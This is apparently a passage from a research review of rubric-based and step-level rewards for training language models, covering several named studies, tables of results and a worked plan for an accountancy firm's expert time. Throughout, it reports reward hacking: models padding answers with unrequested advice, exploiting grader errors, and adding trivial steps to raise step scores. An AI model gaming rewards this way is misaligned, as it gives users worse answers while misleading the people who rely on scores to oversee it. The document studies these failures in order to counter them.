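Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, stopping ordinary training at its best point would have produced a better model than training with dropout to step 600. But finding that point requires a stronger judge, which cost about 20 times as much per token as the training grader. The stronger judge also graded against rubrics, so these results are weak evidence about faults the rubrics don't cover.

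*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) focuses on rubrics that score an answer by a weighted sum of criteria. Under these rubrics, an answer that misses the most important decision can recover the points with advice nobody asked for. Ordinary rubric training raised Qwen3-4B's score on HealthBench's prompt-specific criteria from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score on a separate set of physicians' criteria, which measure whether the answer gets the main decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In response to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that prompt.

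The incentive was visible before any training. When the researchers edited the original model's answers, naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

Their remedy sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of the task. In a medical case, the stages might be ruling out an emergency, choosing tests and deciding where to send the patient. A group earns its weight only if the answer meets every criterion in it and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. If the model meets each criterion independently, then

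value of meeting one criterion = weight of its group × probability of meeting all the others in the group

Suppose a group has three criteria. If the model meets each of the first two 10 percent of the time, meeting the last one is worth 1 percent of the group's weight. If it meets each of the first two 90 percent of the time, meeting the last one is worth 81 percent. With a plain sum and equal weights, it would be worth one-third in both cases, so the model could raise its score by meeting the easy criteria and ignoring the hard ones.

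Grouping raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8, still far below the original's 54.1, and an 8-billion-parameter model's score from 29.5 to 45.8. Part of this gain came from the new failure clauses, but grouping the old criteria word for word still recovered about a third of the loss. Giving one overall score for the whole list, as in Gunjal and colleagues' most successful method, recovered nearly 40 percent. Missing criteria therefore can't fully explain the decline. The problem also varies by subject. In creative and practical writing, judges without a rubric almost always preferred the model trained with the ordinary sum.

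*Rubric Armor* repairs gaps in rubrics. One AI model writes a deliberately bad answer that meets every criterion, a second confirms that the answer has a serious fault, and a third revises the rubric to catch it. The cycle repeats up to seven times. Across nine test sets, the repaired rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1 percent of the time, compared with 70.1 percent before repair. Writing out the bad answers mattered, because accuracy reached only 71.7 percent when the first model just described possible faults.

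Models trained on the repaired rubrics had the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons with other methods. Yang, Zhang and colleagues call this indirect evidence of less reward hacking, because they did not track whether quality fell as training continued. The method can repair only the faults that its AI judge detects. Most models can catch an error such as placing Paris in Asia, but they may miss one that depends on knowing that a particular firm never mentions an appeal in a first letter.

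### Sutton's argument against built-in knowledge

A decomposition can be complete and well graded and still limit a system. Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, made the general case in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that AI researchers repeatedly make the mistake of building their own understanding of a problem into a system. In his account, this helps in the short term and is satisfying, but progress then levels off, and a more general method eventually overtakes the system by using more computing power.

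Sutton's examples include chess, where massive search beat programs built around human strategy, and Go, where search and learning from self-play did the same about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed features such as edges. He concluded that researchers should build in methods for making discoveries rather than what people already know.

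His evidence is historical, so it can't be used to predict when a particular piece of knowledge will stop being useful. But it fits several results on how to do a task. Automatically optimized skills beat human-written ones overall, and the tight cylinder that Bonsai's engineers drew around the block made a good policy harder to find. A factory that needs a working robot this year may still be right to use its engineers' decomposition, even if a general method would do better in five years.

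The argument is much weaker for statements of what people want. In chess and Go, the rules already define winning, so more search finds better ways to reach a known goal. A parent playing against a young child may want a close game instead, and searching for winning moves won't reveal that.

Mahmoud and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. They repeated the weak-grader medical run with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The larger models earned higher scores from the panel but were just as prone to exploit the grader's mistakes, with exploitation rates that also started near 39 percent and rose by about 25 points.

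Using more computing power for the grader helps, as the difference between GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B shows. General models have also learned a lot about what people usually want from human writing, so an expert may not need to write a criterion against false claims. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiment, a model with a reference answer wrote slightly better rubrics than people did. Sutton's lesson may therefore apply to writing criteria by hand. But a model still needs a written rule, an example or a choice to learn what a particular person wants.

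Many expert decompositions mix steps the expert wants for their own sake with advice about method. One way to separate them is to ask whether the expert would still want a step if the system could get an equally good result without it. If not, the step is advice about method and suits potential-based shaping. Rewarding such a step directly risks teaching the system to collect the reward repeatedly without finishing the task, as happened with the bicycle that rode in circles.

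Some steps that look like method are part of the goal. The US Geological Survey's choice of probability distribution is one, because an agency that has adopted the convention wants results that follow it. The adviser's instruction to check each penalty before writing could be either. If she includes it only to prevent mistakes, a better system might find a more reliable way to get the figure right. If the firm must be able to show an auditor that someone checked, even a system that never makes mistakes has to do the check.

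## Methods that combine decomposition with preferences

An adviser who wants someone to check every penalty can give feedback on the finished letter or on the check itself. Researchers call feedback on the final result "outcome supervision" and feedback on each step "process supervision". Process supervision needs a decomposition, because someone has to split the work into steps before a person can judge them.

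### Right answers with wrong reasoning

Suppose the accountancy firm's system applies the wrong daily rate to the wrong number of days, and the two errors cancel. An adviser who checks only the figure will approve the letter, and the next client's figure may be wrong.

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, measured two kinds of error in language models' solutions to school mathematics problems. Final-answer error is the share of problems with a wrong answer. Trace error is the share of correctly answered problems whose written solution contains at least one wrong step.

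They also trained two reward models to choose among 96 attempts at each problem. The outcome-supervised model learned to predict, after every step, whether the attempt would end in the right answer. For the process-supervised model, people marked the first major mistake in each solution, so earlier steps counted as correct and later ones as incorrect. This produced 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions. With about six steps per solution, the mark has seven possible values, including "no mistake", so it can carry up to 2.8 bits of information, compared with at most one bit for a verdict on the final answer.

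| What the model learned from | How it chose an attempt | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own solutions with right answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Its own solutions with right answers | Outcome-supervised model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Solutions written by people | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Solutions written by people | Outcome-supervised model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
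| Solutions written by people | Process-supervised model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Learning from final answers alone gave almost as many right answers as imitating people, but with more faulty reasoning behind them. Surprisingly, the outcome-supervised reward model's predictions agreed more closely with the human step labels than with the outcome labels it had trained on, though Uesato and colleagues say this may be peculiar to this dataset. The gap between the error rates of 4.4 and 3.5 percent is too small to matter. The 4.4 percent would be 0.6 percent if an error counted only when both raters saw it, and 8.3 percent if one rater was enough.

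Process supervision had a clearer advantage on harder problems. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) found that it significantly outperformed outcome supervision on the MATH dataset, where their best model solved 78 percent of a representative subset. They used about 800,000 step labels, roughly 80 times as many as the earlier study, and found that choosing which solutions to label made the labels more useful. Longer solutions may also explain part of the difference, since it is harder to locate a mistake from a wrong final answer when there are more steps.

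### The cost and abuse of step labels

Few organisations can pay experts for 800,000 labels. One alternative is to have the model continue from a given step many times and count how often it reaches the right answer. According to *PRO-Step* (2026), developers have used such automated trials to train step-level reward models on a larger scale. With agents, it is often unclear whether a single action is correct, so developers have to estimate this from the eventual outcome (*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, 2026).

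Labels made this way are easy to produce, but they measure only whether a step helps to reach the outcome. If the firm's system skips the check that an auditor requires and still gets the penalty right, an expert would mark the omission as a mistake, but automated trials would not.

Most of this research still concerns formal reasoning, where each step can be checked by logic, but a few projects have extended it to specialist work. *BioPRM* (2026) covers laboratory protocols in biology. *Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation* (2024) splits a doctor's note into the patient's problems and then into steps. It also scores each problem for completeness, because scores for the steps in a note cannot show what the note omits. One note scored badly because its plan left out an MRI scan.

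Models can also exploit step-level rewards. Suppose a solution has three steps that score 1, 1 and 0, an average of 0.67. Adding seven trivial but correct steps raises the average to 0.9 without fixing the mistake. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports this kind of padding in training. When the average step score made up 40 percent of the reward, the number of steps rose steadily. Under a different formula, models wrote single-step solutions instead.

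The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a reward model that favours plausible-looking steps may teach a system to sound correct while becoming less reliable. For this reason, *VeriGate* (2026) considers step-level reward models problematic as the main reward. Developers can reduce this risk by adding automated checks. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes one method for writing code in which rewards for reasoning depend on the result of running the code.

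### Finding criteria that the experts missed

Comparisons can also help to fill gaps in a rubric. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, propose OnlineRubrics, which revises the rubric for each prompt during training:

1. The model in training writes eight answers, and a control model writes another eight. The control is either the original model or the version from the previous training step.
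2. A second language model, o3-mini, compares the answers in pairs and lists differences that the existing rubric doesn't cover.
3. It turns the meaningful differences into weighted criteria and merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new ones.
4. A grader scores the answers on the old and new criteria together, and the model trains on those scores.

The comparisons therefore come from a model, while experts contribute through the original rubrics. People wrote about 49,000 criteria for these rubrics, covering 3,364 training prompts.

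Rezaei and colleagues justify the method with a bound. If the true reward is a weighted sum of criteria and the rubric contains only some of them, then

error in the training update ≤ C × total weight of the missing criteria

where C depends on the model in training. Each missing criterion that the method finds lowers this limit. But the bound assumes that the listed criteria are right, and a wrong addition would introduce an error of its own.

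One of their examples shows the risk. A user asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric rewards any answer that mentions limewater turning milky. One answer adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, which is false because sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky. Rezaei and colleagues treat this claim as a good feature that the rubric overlooks, but a chemist would reject a criterion that rewarded it.

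Training Qwen2.5-7B produced the following results. The GPQA-Diamond figures come from models trained on the expert science prompts, and the others from models trained on general prompts.

| Rubric used in training | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | Arena-Hard | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 | 34.7 |
| Human-written | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 | 36.2 |
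| Plus criteria from single answers | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 | 33.6 |
| Plus criteria from comparisons with the original model | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 | 37.6 |
| Plus criteria from comparisons with the previous version | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 | 38.1 |

The paper's headline gain of up to 8 percentage points over human-written rubrics comes from AlpacaEval, where the better version gained 8.6 points, but only 2.4 after correction for length. On GPQA-Diamond, a science test with 198 questions, the gain was 1.9 points, or about four questions.

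Comparing answers seems to help, because criteria drawn from single answers did worse on all four measures. In the researchers' own test on expert prompts, however, criteria from single answers did about as well as criteria from comparisons with the previous version. They led to a slightly higher win rate (57.1 against 56.5 percent) but a slightly lower rubric score (40.9 against 41.5).

### Learning rubrics from preferences

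A developer who has many preferences but no written criteria could ask a model to write a rubric. Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, tested whether this improves the model's judgments. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Tulu3 and Qwen3, to choose the better of two answers, then gave each a rubric that the same model had written before this training. Average accuracy over four benchmarks fell from 55.0 to 52.8 percent for Tulu3 and rose from 74.7 to 75.6 percent for Qwen3.

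These averages hide large differences between rubrics. On 300 difficult pairs, most of the damage came from rubrics that GPT-5 had rated as poor:

| Rubric | Tulu3 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
| Random | 48.3% | 62.4% |
| Rated good | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| Rated poor | 39.6% | 49.3% |

GPT-5 rated the rubrics partly on how well they distinguished the preferred answer from the other one, so some of the difference follows from how a good rubric was defined. Still, bad criteria clearly led the models to make mistakes they would otherwise have avoided.

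C2 uses preferences to separate helpful rubrics from misleading ones. For each pair, the model writes 16 rubrics, and the method computes a margin with and without each one:

m = log P(preferred answer) − log P(other answer)

Suppose the model gives the preferred answer a 60 percent chance without a rubric, a margin of 0.41. A rubric that raises this to 80 percent, a margin of 1.39, counts as helpful. One that lowers it to 30 percent, a margin of −0.85, counts as misleading. One that lowers it to 55 percent is neither, because the model still makes the right choice. The method keeps the strongest rubric of each kind. It then trains one model to write rubrics like the helpful ones, and another to identify misleading rubrics and ignore them.

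This raised average accuracy to 58.3 percent for Tulu3 and 78.5 percent for Qwen3. When nine out of ten rubrics were poor, Qwen3 scored about 70 percent with C2's training and 52 percent with ordinary training. C2 required 5,000 preferences and no human-written criteria. But the preferences came from a dataset of AI feedback, so these results don't show how well the method recovers what experts want.

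*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar method, Rubric-ARM. One model writes a rubric after reading only the prompt, and another, the judge, uses the rubric to compare two answers. Both earn a reward when the judge picks the preferred answer. The models train in turns, starting with the judge, because the rubric writer learns little from a judge that applies rubrics badly.

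Rubric-ARM averaged 74.8 percent on the benchmarks, compared with 70.1 percent for an earlier system whose two models were trained only to imitate examples. The average fell to 72.4 percent when the rubric writer was trained first. On creative writing, which was not in its training data, Rubric-ARM scored 63 percent and the earlier system scored 60 percent.

It also improved the models trained on its judgments. Qwen2.5-7B's length-controlled AlpacaEval score rose from 36.2 to 44.0, a larger gain than OnlineRubrics achieved with the same model. However, the two papers report different starting scores, so their tests may not have been identical.

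C2 and Rubric-ARM reward a rubric for predicting the person's choices, whether or not it states their real reason. In the earlier box example, "Is the box red?" would earn full reward because it would predict every training choice. ReCouPLe avoids this problem by having the person give a reason, whereas C2 and Rubric-ARM have to infer one. The inferred reason is written in words, though, so an expert can read the criterion and delete it if it is wrong.

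*Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives experts a larger role. An expert writes a guideline for judging answers. For each pair of answers, a language model lists how the two differ, then uses the guideline to write criteria for that pair. Another model proposes edits to the guideline, and the system keeps the versions that lead to judgments most often matching human labels on about 2,000 pairs. On a separate benchmark, accuracy rose from 85.4 percent with the expert's first draft to 90.7 percent with the edited guideline. For specialist subjects, experts also review proposed edits before the system adopts them.

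### Using several types of feedback

In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues taught agents to play Atari games from demonstrations and preferences. This is one of the best-known early combinations of the two, and it used them in separate phases, as InstructGPT later did. A demonstration can show an agent how to reach parts of a game that it might never find on its own, and people can then compare its attempts there.

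Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, tried combining several types of feedback. They simulated six types for robot and driving tasks: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions and comparisons between descriptions. A description gave a score to a group of similar situations and actions. They trained a separate reward model on 10,000 pieces of feedback of each type.

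No type of feedback was best on every task. Descriptions and comparisons between descriptions generally produced the best agents, but demonstrations did best on a swimming task. Ordinary comparisons had no special advantage. A reward model's correlation with the true reward also poorly predicted an agent's performance. Some agents trained to walk like a human came close to expert performance with rewards that correlated only weakly with the true reward.

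The researchers then combined all six reward models, either by averaging their predictions or by giving more weight to the more certain predictions. For a simulated cheetah, the combination matched the best single type of feedback. For a two-legged walker, it did no better than the average single type, and sometimes worse, despite using six sets of feedback instead of one.

In an earlier trial with the cheetah, every pair of feedback types without corrections did better than either type alone, but adding corrections made the results worse. Averaging the reward models gives a bad model as much influence as a good one. Weighting them by certainty helps only if the bad model is uncertain, which it may not be.

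These results may overstate how well descriptions work. The simulation calculated each score from the true rewards of many similar situations, which no expert could do 10,000 times. It also allowed the same number of pieces of feedback for every type, although a demonstration usually takes longer to give than a rating.

### A plan for 40 hours of expert time

Suppose the accountancy firm can spare two advisers for 20 hours each, and already has a capable language model to draft its letters. It could divide the time as follows:

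| Task | Hours | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Interview the advisers about their decisions | 6 | Steps, decisions and exceptions |
| Write model letters and criteria | 8 | 12 letters and a rubric |
| Compare drafts | 10 | About 300 judgments |
| Resolve conflicts between choices and criteria | 6 | A revised rubric |
| Mark the first mistake in penalty calculations | 4 | 40 checked calculations |
| Judge unusual cases kept out of development | 6 | A test of 60 letters |

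No study has tested this plan as a whole, and the division of hours is a matter of judgment. The evidence for the individual tasks varies.

Good evidence supports the interviews, since skilled surgeons left out most of their decisions when they taught, and structured questions recovered some of them. Writing the model letters before comparing drafts fits what Jeon and colleagues and Larian and colleagues found for small budgets, but their simulated teachers never made mistakes. The choice of 12 letters is a guess.

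At the lawyers' median speed in JudgmentBench, ten hours is enough for about 310 comparisons. All 40 hours would yield 1,250, fewer than the roughly 2,000 that Gao and colleagues' reward models needed to do much better than chance. C2's 5,000 preferences would take about 160 hours. The firm should therefore use its comparisons to test the rubric instead of training a reward model on them.

Perhaps a third of the pairs should set a short, clear letter against a long, vague one. There is strong evidence that the system needs such pairs to tell clarity from length, but none for the figure of a third. Both advisers should also judge the same 30 pairs. If they agree only slightly more than half the time, they should stop and discuss their disagreements, because more comparisons would add very little.

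Next, a grader applies the rubric to the same pairs. Where the grader favours the letter the adviser rejected, a language model can suggest a missing criterion, which an adviser can accept, change or delete. If 60 pairs conflict, six hours allows six minutes for each. This assumes six minutes is long enough to spot a bad suggestion. The results from OnlineRubrics and Jia and colleagues support making suggestions this way, and Kawabata and Sugawara show why someone should filter them.

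Step labels suit penalty calculations because an adviser can say exactly where a calculation went wrong. Uesato and colleagues show that faulty steps can still lead to a right answer. Forty calculations are far too few to train a reward model, but the firm can use them to test a program that checks the calculations.

The advisers spend the last six hours on cases they have not used to write or revise the rubric, such as a client who has been in hospital or an executor writing for someone who has died. The evidence on distribution shift strongly supports testing on unfamiliar cases, though the advisers have to judge which ones matter. If none of the 60 letters has a serious fault, the firm can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 5 percent of letters on similar cases would have one.
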